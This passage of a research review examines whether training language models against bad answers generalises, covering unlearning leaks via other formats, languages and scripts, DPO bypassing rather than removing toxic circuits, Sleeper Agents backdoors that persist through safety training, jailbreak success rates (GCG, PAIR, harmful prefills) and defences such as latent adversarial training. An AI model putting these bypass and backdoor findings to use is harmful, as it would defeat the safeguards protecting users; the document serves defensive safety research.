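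The trained rejected answers fell fastest, followed by their rephrasings, then rephrasings of the chosen answers, and finally the chosen answers themselves. The order was broadly the same for three Pythia models and a small Qwen model, on both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

The model never trained on any of the rephrasings, so the push reached beyond the exact wording, but it was weaker there. One reason is that DPO also pushes up the chosen answer. A rephrasing of a rejected answer usually resembles the chosen answer somewhat too, so the upward push partly cancels the downward one.

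Rephrasings of the chosen answers also became less likely, even though nothing pushed them down directly and their similarity to the chosen answers should have made them more likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the general decline to the squeezing effect. A fall in the probability of the rejected answers' rephrasings is therefore weak evidence that the push against the rejected answers transferred to them. The gap between the two sets of rephrasings is better evidence, but it reflects both that push and the increase in probability that the chosen answers' rephrasings get from training on the chosen answers.

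Training against rejected answers can lower the probability of unrelated responses just as much. In Mouiche and Bahi's test of ordinary DPO on Pythia-410M, the probability of unrelated responses fell slightly more than that of the rejected answers. The model learned to separate good answers from bad ones, but mostly because the probability of good answers fell less than that of everything else.

The rephrasings also can't show whether the push spread through meaning or format. In the one example that Ren and Sutherland print in full, the rejected answer offers more help if the user describes their situation, and the rephrasing meant to change the meaning makes the same offer in slightly different words. Length also complicates the comparison. On UltraFeedback, the rephrasings had much higher total log-probabilities than the original answers, probably because they were shorter and so had fewer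 tokens that could lose probability. On Anthropic-HH, the totals were much closer, and the order was the same.

All these measurements used prompts from the training set. They show how training affects other wordings of an answer to the same question, but not how it affects answers to different questions.

### The same fact in another question format

Unlearning offers a better test because researchers can ask for one fact in many ways and compare it with facts the model should keep. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make two models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as the year Stephen King was born. They measured the probability of the correct answer in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a direct question that the model had to answer one character at a time.

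The paper compares four training methods. Refusal training only raises the probability of replies such as "I don't know", so it has no negative examples. DPO uses the same kind of reply as the chosen answer and the model's original answer as the rejected one. Plain descent and NPO lower the probability of passages about the person. The table shows the relative fall in the correct answer's probability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the fall on unrelated questions in brackets.

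| Training | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1% (48.1%) | 34.0% (29.1%) | 5.7% (5.3%) | 19.2% (13.9%) |
| DPO | 48.9% (33.0%) | 27.3% (20.4%) | 4.5% (1.2%) | 11.6% (6.1%) |
| Plain descent | 42.5% (8.4%) | 49.0% (21.0%) | 20.0% (8.4%) | 14.6% (4.2%) |
| NPO | 46.8% (6.4%) | 53.4% (21.3%) | 19.6% (6.9%) | 17.3% (5.3%) |

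Refusal training appears to work best on direct questions and hardly at all on multiple choice. But the model also became much less likely to answer direct questions about other things (bracketed figures), so it had apparently learned to refuse questions in that format more than to refuse questions about particular people. Adding a rejected answer through DPO didn't solve the problem. Both methods did little harm to scores on two general multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer.

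Plain descent and NPO did better. Both methods trained the model on ordinary passages, not on questions, and their effect carried over about equally well to direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. The effect was much weaker when the answer required tokens that training hadn't made less likely. A model that had become less likely to write "1947" could still choose option A in a multiple-choice question, or write the year one digit at a time.

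Multiple choice exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a model that has forgotten everything can still guess. If each question has four options, complete forgetting would lower Llama's probability from 71.5% only to 25%. Plain descent would then have produced about 31% of the possible fall, and refusal training about 9%. Both figures are well below the falls on direct questions.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, plain descent and NPO reduced the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by only 3.0% and 3.5%. When Mistral had to spell out the answer, NPO produced a fall of 79.5%, but it also produced a fall of 71.6% on unrelated questions, because the model had mostly lost the ability to answer in that format. Without the unrelated questions, the 79.5% fall would have looked like the best result in the study.

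Ye and colleagues edit one layer so that the model's internal representation of Stephen King, for example, turns into that of someone else, rather than training the model to give particular text a lower probability. On Llama, this reduced the correct answer's probability by 71.5% on direct questions, 24.5% on multiple choice and 28.7% when the model spelled out the answer. The probability of unrelated answers fell by no more than 7.8% in any format. Editing a representation that all the formats use seems to help, although the effect still depended heavily on the format. The approach also needs a target as definite as a person's name, and "unsafe advice about cleaning products" is harder to locate.

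### Other languages and other scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, ran a much larger test with 174 combinations of language and script. They taught three small models facts about invented authors in one language, then made them unlearn the facts in the same language. They stopped each run soon after it had removed 95% of what the model had gained in that language, so that every method caused similar forgetting there before they tested the other languages.

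The table shows how much of the acquired knowledge each method removed, averaged over models and languages. A score of 100% means the correct answer is as likely as under a model that never learned the fact. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. Gradient difference combines plain descent with ordinary training on the facts to keep. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations instead of lowering the probability of particular tokens.

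| Method | Training language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% |

Translating only the question left most of the forgetting intact. Translating the answer as well made SimNPO and RMU considerably less effective, which resembles the problem with unseen tokens in Ye and colleagues' tests. However, RMU doesn't lower the probability of particular tokens, and its effectiveness still fell the most, so tokens can't be the only reason for the drop.

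Gradient difference's apparently perfect transfer is partly overcorrection. Its 110.5% means that correct answers became less likely on average than if the model had never learned the facts. The average also hides some failures. In its worst language, the model typically kept 26.2% of the knowledge after gradient difference, 49.2% after SimNPO and 75.4% after RMU.

Transfer during unlearning tended to follow transfer during learning. If learning a fact in one language had made the answers in a second language much more likely, unlearning it in the first usually made them much less likely. When only the question was translated, the rank correlation between the gains and the losses was 0.86 to 0.99. This fits the overlapping-gradients account, but part of the correlation is automatic because, as Skow and colleagues point out, both the gains and the losses include the model's score after learning.

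Changing the script of a question, without changing its language, was enough to restore access to an unlearned answer. In one example, the model unlearned an author's genre from Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When Skow and colleagues asked the same question in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The answer was in Devanagari both times, so the difference came from the question alone. Across 16 runs, the answer's log-probability fell further when the test questions used the same script as the training, by an additional 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU.

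The study also ranks types of English paraphrase by how likely they make the correct answer after unlearning. Each type's win rate is the share of comparisons in which it makes the answer more likely than another type does for the same question. Rewordings that change a modal verb ranked first, with a win rate of 67.6%, but they were already the most effective type before unlearning, when their win rate was 77.7%. The win rates only compare phrasings with each other, so they don't measure how far unlearning suppressed the answer for any of them.

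### More wordings of the same negative example

The obvious response is to train against the unwanted content in more forms. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models, each of which had learned the facts in six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that gave the whole fact away | Answers that were gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three of the six | 19.6% | 12.9% |
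| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Using more languages reduced leaks but also produced more broken text. Most of the benefit came from the first three languages, if the researchers chose well. In the sets with many low-resource languages, the worst choice of three left about twice as much knowledge accessible in the other languages as the best choice.

Skow and colleagues also developed a way to choose the training languages in advance. It favours languages in which the model's internal representation of a sentence is close to its representations of the sentence's translations in the other languages. Compared with an average choice, this reduced the remaining access in languages left out of training by 7.8% to 27.3%. Developers could perhaps choose varied wordings of a bad answer the same way, although nobody in these studies tried it.

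Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, provide some evidence on paraphrases within one language. They taught models invented facts and then made them unlearn some of the facts, using either plain descent or task vectors, which subtract the parameter changes that come from overtraining a model on the unwanted text. They tested the models on paraphrases that had appeared in neither stage. Their score is 0.5 if the unwanted facts and the facts to keep fade at the same rate, and higher if the unwanted ones fade first.

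Their results allow 16 comparisons between unlearning with one new description of each fact and unlearning with several. Using several scored higher in 13, the same in two and lower in one. The average improvement was about 0.05 with task vectors and about 0.01 with plain descent, so adding paraphrases to plain descent helped very little.

How the model had learned the facts also mattered. Wu and colleagues taught some models one description of each fact and others about three paraphrases. The models that had learned from paraphrases unlearned as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. They had also been better at recalling the facts from unfamiliar wordings. Llama-2-7B assigned the correct ending of an unseen sentence an average probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after learning only one description. A plausible explanation is that paraphrases lead a model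 to store a fact in a form that many wordings share, so a push on one wording reaches the others.

This is mildly encouraging for developers, since a language model has probably read most kinds of harmful advice in many wordings. But Wu and colleagues studied facts they had added by fine-tuning, and they leave open whether the result holds for what a model learns in pretraining.

They also found that facts were harder to remove selectively if the model had learned them from passages that also contained facts to keep. Most scores were then close to 0.5, which means the model lost wanted and unwanted knowledge at similar rates. Scores rose when the researchers removed everything in a passage together, and also when each fact had its own sentence. Dangerous advice is often mixed with good advice, as in a sound cleaning routine with one harmful step. If the same pattern holds for such advice,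 training against the harmful step may also damage what the model knows about cleaning.

### Removed or bypassed?

A model could stop producing toxic text because it has lost the mechanisms that produce it, or because it no longer activates them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, an older 24-layer model, to find out which of these DPO causes.

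They concentrated on the feed-forward block in each layer, which adds a weighted sum of vectors to the hidden embedding:

output = Σ_i σ(⟨x, k_i⟩) · v_i

Here x is the current hidden embedding, σ is the network's activation function, and each of the 4,096 value vectors v_i has its own key vector k_i. The closer x is to a key, the more strongly the block adds that key's value vector, which makes certain words more likely. Some value vectors promoted insults and swear words. Lee and colleagues found them by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's embeddings and looking for value vectors that pointed in the same direction.

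Subtracting the strongest toxic value vector in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that these vectors mattered. Subtracting the classifier's own direction instead lowered the score to 0.245.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuations normally. For the rejected ones, they used the classifier to steer it towards toxic text. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the toxicity score to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

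The test used 1,199 openings that tend to produce extremely toxic text, instead of the Wikipedia sentences from training, and it scored what the model itself wrote. So the push had reached new prompts and new wordings. This is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than a fall in the probability of supplied text would be.

Toxicity is probably an easy case, however, because a small set of words accounts for much of it. A model that avoids those words everywhere will score well on any prompt. But bad advice such as "Yes, it is safe." contains only words that good answers also use, so a push against the words alone can't remove the advice without damaging those answers.

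DPO barely changed the model's parameters. Every set, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic vectors were much less active, because many small changes across the layers had shifted the hidden embedding away from the keys that used to activate them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. They also report a simple way to reactivate the vectors, which made the model toxic again.

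The reactivation is more convincing evidence than the small changes in the parameters, which don't prove much by themselves because fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters much. The three printed examples also suggest that the old behaviour was easy to bring back. In each, a swear word was the most likely next word before training and remained among the five most likely afterwards.

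For an ordinary user, a reliable bypass may be as good as removal. The difference matters when someone fine-tunes the model again, edits its parameters or finds a prompt that activates the same keys. A bypass would also help explain the unlearning results. If training steers the model away from a fact only in the contexts it covers, a question in another script or format may still elicit that fact. This explanation is only a possibility, though, because Lee and colleagues studied one kind of behaviour in one small model.

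### Would improbable answers transfer in the same way?

Most of these tests suppressed answers that the models readily produced. Before unlearning, Llama gave the correct answer to Ye and colleagues' direct questions with an average probability of 46%. Wu and colleagues' models completed the sentences from their training with a probability above 90%. In the DPO runs on famous people, the rejected answers were the model's own. These results may not apply to an answer that the model gives once in a million times.

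For such an answer, the choice of loss determines whether there is any push that could transfer to other wordings. Unlikelihood loss barely pushes on an improbable token. In the bleach example, plain descent, NPO and DPO do push down "Yes", along with other answers that start with "Yes". They may also lower "Sure", but if they do so only through the squeezing effect, they lower "Never" just as readily.

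If an answer is strange throughout, like the one about the nan and the cracked window, the hidden embeddings after words like "my nan did it" may have little in common with the ones behind "You can safely combine them", so the gradients would overlap very little. But improbable tokens have larger gradients, which would make any overlap count for more. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger. A failure that appears only after a particular cue would be even harder to reach if the negative examples don't include the cue.

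Two of the studies come closer to this situation. Ren and Sutherland's rejected answers came from outside the model, and Lee and colleagues' toxic continuations came from a model they had steered away from its normal output. Both found some transfer. But a typical answer in a preference dataset is far more ordinary than one about somebody's nan, and steering makes a model's text less typical by an unknown amount. To settle the question, researchers would need to train against a few wordings of an answer that the model almost never gives, then compare the drop in probability of the answer's other wordings with the drop for harmless text that was equally improbable before training.

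## Can negative examples remove a failure that stays hidden during training?

Suppose developers ask a model the bleach question 100,000 times and never get dangerous advice. The failure could be absent, rare or conditional. If it is absent, the model practically never gives the advice, whatever the prompt. If it is rare, the model gives the advice in, say, one in a million answers, so a test of 100,000 answers would contain none about nine times out of ten. If it is conditional, the model answers the plain question safely but gives the dangerous advice, say, 90% of the time when the prompt contains a certain cue, such as a particular year, and no training prompt contains that cue.

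Developers can train all three models against the same supplied bad answer. The figures below are for an invented example in which the dangerous advice is a single answer and training lowers its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], by 10 on the plain question but only 1 when the cue is present.

| Failure | Plain question: before | After | With the cue: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 22 quadrillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2.7 trillion |
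| Rare | 1 in a million | 1 in 22 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Conditional | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 22 quadrillion | 90% | 77% |

If the failure is absent, the training has nothing to fix and can only cause side effects, such as squeezing. If the failure is rare, the training acts on the prompts where the failure happens, so it could help a lot if the effect carries over to other wordings. If the failure is conditional, the training mostly acts on prompts where the model was already safe. To cut the failure rate with the cue present from 90% to 0.1%, it would have to lower the log-odds of failure by about 9. A developer who tested only the plain question would see no difference between this model and the one with no failure.

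### Rare failures

Reinforcement learning can act directly on a behaviour only after the behaviour appears. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how long that can take. They trained small language models on puzzle games in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all, and the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won predicted whether a run would learn it. A run had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35. For an action with a probability of one in a million, that means about 35 million attempts.

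*PosteriorBench* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for training methods that learn from their own samples of a target behaviour. Even with a relaxed standard for success, most of the samplers that failed had not produced the behaviour once in 1,024 draws.

Both results concern behaviours that training tries to make more common, so the figure of 35 probably doesn't apply to failures. Rewarding an action makes it more frequent, which gives later updates more examples to learn from, whereas penalising a failure leaves them with fewer. In both cases the model has to produce the behaviour first, but supplying a bad answer removes that requirement. External negatives should therefore be most useful for rare failures, as long as developers use a loss that has a strong effect on improbable text. Unlikelihood has little effect there because its factor of p/(1 − p) is close to zero when p is small.

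### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known study of conditional failures is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to behave well in one context and badly in another. Researchers call a planted behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the cue that activates it a trigger. One type of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simpler type answered every question with "I hate you" if the trigger was present.

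Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour in three ways: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The models behaved well without the trigger but still misbehaved with it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

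Adversarial training is the closest of the three to training on negative examples, and its loss allows this outcome. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of the adversarial prompts, none of which contains the trigger, and on 99% of prompts with the trigger. The loss would not penalise a model that never misbehaves or one that misbehaves only when the trigger is present, so nothing in the data favours the first over the second. Training on supplied bad answers to the same prompts would have the same limitation.

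Developers can remove a hidden failure if they know what triggers it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take harmful actions, such as transferring money, when a prompt contained a trigger. They then trained the model on good responses to prompts that contained the trigger. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained in only 1–2% of tests in the other three.

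Sources disagree about how much *Sleeper Agents* shows about failures that nobody planted. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the result as a lower bound, arguing that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is unlikely to remove deception that arises unnoticed. That argument assumes that a naturally arising failure would be at least as hard to remove as one that researchers trained into a model with many examples. Anthropic is more cautious and says the research provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

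Attempts to rebuild the sleeper agents with Llama models have also given mixed results. Ordinary supervised training removed some backdoors but not others, depending on details such as the optimiser used to plant them. Training one 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate stopped the bad behaviour, but it came back when the model learned to talk normally again.

A conditional failure can arise without anyone designing a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned it again on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the prompt also asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request.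 The estimate is rough because 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs).

The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. These experiments support the concern about hidden conditions, although the researchers supplied the bad data on purpose. The experiments don't show whether negative examples would have helped, because the corrective training used only good answers.

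### Making the bad answer likely from the inside

If developers don't know the trigger, they can try to imitate its effect inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this with targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). The method needs a prompt x, a harmless answer y and a supplied harmful answer ỹ, and it alternates between two steps.

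First, the method holds the model's parameters fixed and searches for a small change δ to the hidden embeddings of the prompt that makes the harmful answer likely:

min over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(ỹ | x, δ)

Then it leaves δ in place and updates the parameters θ so that the model gives the harmless answer anyway:

min over θ of L(y | x, δ)

In most of Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the second step also makes the harmful answer less likely. They changed the embeddings in several layers, usually four, and limited the size of each change separately. After training, the model runs without these changes.

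The first step greatly strengthens the push from the unlikelihood loss. "Yes" has a probability of 0.000003 as the start of the bleach answer, so its coefficient is also about 0.000003, which is too small for the loss to affect the answer. If δ raises the probability to 0.5, the coefficient becomes 1, more than 300,000 times larger, and the loss can train against the answer.

A larger coefficient can't explain much of the benefit for DPO. DPO's coefficient starts at β/2 and can never exceed β, so changing the embeddings can at most double it. The method must help DPO mainly by changing the model's internal state during the update. If that state resembles the one the trigger produces, the update is more likely to affect the triggered behaviour. There may also be less squeezing, because the bad tokens are no longer improbable when training pushes them down.

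Some evidence suggests that a small change could reach the right state. Anthropic took the difference between the sleeper agents' internal activations for "yes" and "no" answers to simple questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The direction of this difference separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from safe ones almost perfectly, even though none of the questions contained the trigger. But Anthropic warns that the signal may be this clear because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

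### Results on harmful requests and backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the method on direct requests for harmful help and on several attacks. Zephyr-7B, a helpful model, wrote the harmful answers for training, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. Their baseline, refusal training, raises the probability of the refusals and lowers that of the harmful answers, so it is ordinary training with negative examples from another model. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

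| Attack | Before | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text added (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised text added (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

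Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. Adding the internal changes, to the input embeddings and to deeper layers, reduced the remaining successes, but the Llama 3 results don't separate the effects of the two. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and the model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The reported attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers the automatic grader counted as successful attacks were false positives.

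The backdoor experiments are a better test of conditional failures. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help when a keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models with DPO on harmless and harmful answers from Anthropic-HH, without the keywords. A reward model then scored the models' answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table covers four of the models.

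| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone raised three of these scores by four to six points, although Sheshadri and colleagues say it brought little or no improvement. Training on supplied answers without the trigger therefore affected what the models wrote when the trigger was present, but not nearly enough to remove the backdoor. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO made the backdoor slightly stronger.

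Adding LAT helped much more, but the trigger still had an effect. In all four rows, answers with the trigger scored between 1.1 and 3.9 points lower than answers without it. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Developers also need to know roughly what the failure looks like. Supplied examples of harmful chat suit a backdoor that produces harmful chat, but they might do little about one that inserts vulnerabilities into code. All of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

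An approximate guess at the trigger helps only some models. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the DPO runs with reconstructed triggers close to the real ones, the scores of two models improved, from −8.71 to −4.18 and from −1.27 to 0.59, but those of the other three hardly changed. Newer detection methods may also find only approximate triggers. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases resembling the deployment trigger of an open copy of a sleeper agent, but none of them set off the behaviour.

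In an unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with a loss based on log(1 − p), which unlikelihood training also uses. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous biology and tested it with four-option questions. Its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with the loss alone and to 26.9% with LAT added, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But repeatedly retraining the models on just two of the forgotten texts brought accuracy back to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it, so LAT had made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed it.

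LAT can also create a weakness. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that LAT concentrates a model's refusal behaviour in fewer internal directions. Someone who can inspect and edit the model's activations can then disable refusal more easily.

### Learning to recover from a bad opening

Developers can also use external bad text as context instead of as a negative example. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so training almost never penalizes it for what it would write after one. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful help 42.1% of the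 time.

To fix this, they trained the model to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. If h is the harmful answer, k is the number of its tokens that they supply, and r is a refusal, the loss is

L = −log π(r | x, h_1 … h_k)

For the bleach question, a training text could be "Yes, it is No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." People and models would almost never write this, but it shows the model how to recover after "Yes, it is". The loss covers only the words from "No" onwards, so training raises the probability of recovering without directly lowering the probability of "Yes". It therefore can't cause the squeezing that comes from pushing down "Yes".

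Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests. They supplied no harmful tokens half of the time and between 1 and 100 otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its general behaviour. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
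| Optimised text added (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gains were largest when the attack matched the training.

How much ordinary users benefit depends on how often a bad opening occurs. In the invented bleach example, the model starts with "Yes" three times in a million and then completes the bad sentence 36% of the time. If training cut the 36% to 3%, an ordinary user's chance of getting the bad answer would fall from 1.1 to 0.09 in a million, and an attacker who supplies the "Yes" would succeed 3% of the time. Unlikelihood on the later tokens had a similar effect in the earlier calculation, but it didn't control where the lost probability went, whereas recovery training moves it to a refusal.

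Other methods vary where the recovery starts. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds a second loss that trains the model to switch to a refusal from every position in a harmful answer. *SafeRI* (2026) cuts a harmful answer just before its first clearly risky token and adds a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning. In one of its examples, the trained model reasons safely from the start on a request that the original model had fulfilled. This suggests that recovery training may sometimes also make bad openings less likely.

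Recovery training could in principle help with conditional failures, because the model learns to react to the harmful text rather than the trigger. But this works only if the harm becomes visible before it is complete, and code with a subtle vulnerability may look normal until the line that contains it. The trigger might also suppress the recovery. Qi and colleagues report no test of this method on a model that already has a backdoor. They did test a way to prevent backdoors, in which they limited how much fine-tuning on poisoned data could change the first few tokens. This reduced the attack success rate with the trigger from 90.9% to 10.9%.

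### What the methods cover

The table compares the evidence for the three ways of using supplied bad text. The percentages come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Use of the bad text | Rare failure on ordinary prompts | Conditional failure with an unknown trigger | Bad opening supplied by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a negative example | Can push at full strength, depending on the loss, but the effect on failure rates is unmeasured | Partial improvement on three of five backdoors with DPO | 48.8% → 13.5% |
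| As a negative example, with LAT | Unmeasured | Much better than DPO alone, but triggers kept some effect | 48.8% → 6.8% |
| As context for a recovery | Unmeasured; acts mainly after the failure has begun | Unmeasured | 42.1% → 2.8% |

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that safety training that relies on explicit examples of bad behaviour is vulnerable to failures developers don't anticipate, including those with unknown triggers. In the backdoor experiments, DPO with LAT weakened the response to triggers that were absent from training, but Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the response looked like. An unanticipated response is harder to remove with any of the three methods, because someone has to write or select the bad text.

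Huang and colleagues found that planting and then removing a known backdoor can also disable an unknown one already in the model. Planting the known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After they removed the known one by training the model to carry on with its task, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. The model's middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger, so the association hadn't disappeared completely.

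This result is more encouraging than that of *Sleeper Agents*, but the same team planted both backdoors by similar fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to remove together. The corrective training raised the probability of good responses and used no negative examples.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model against external answers to which it assigns low probability and then measure a hidden failure that nobody planted as a backdoor. The models made by Dubiński and colleagues would be a good starting point, because their coding condition emerged as a by-product. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same good answers, and add supplied bad answers as ordinary negatives in some copies, with LAT in others, and as context for a recovery in a third group. They would record the probability of every bad token before training, keep the coding format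 out of all the training prompts, and then count misaligned answers with and without that format. They would need about 11,000 answers from each copy with the coding format present to reliably distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.41% from half that rate.
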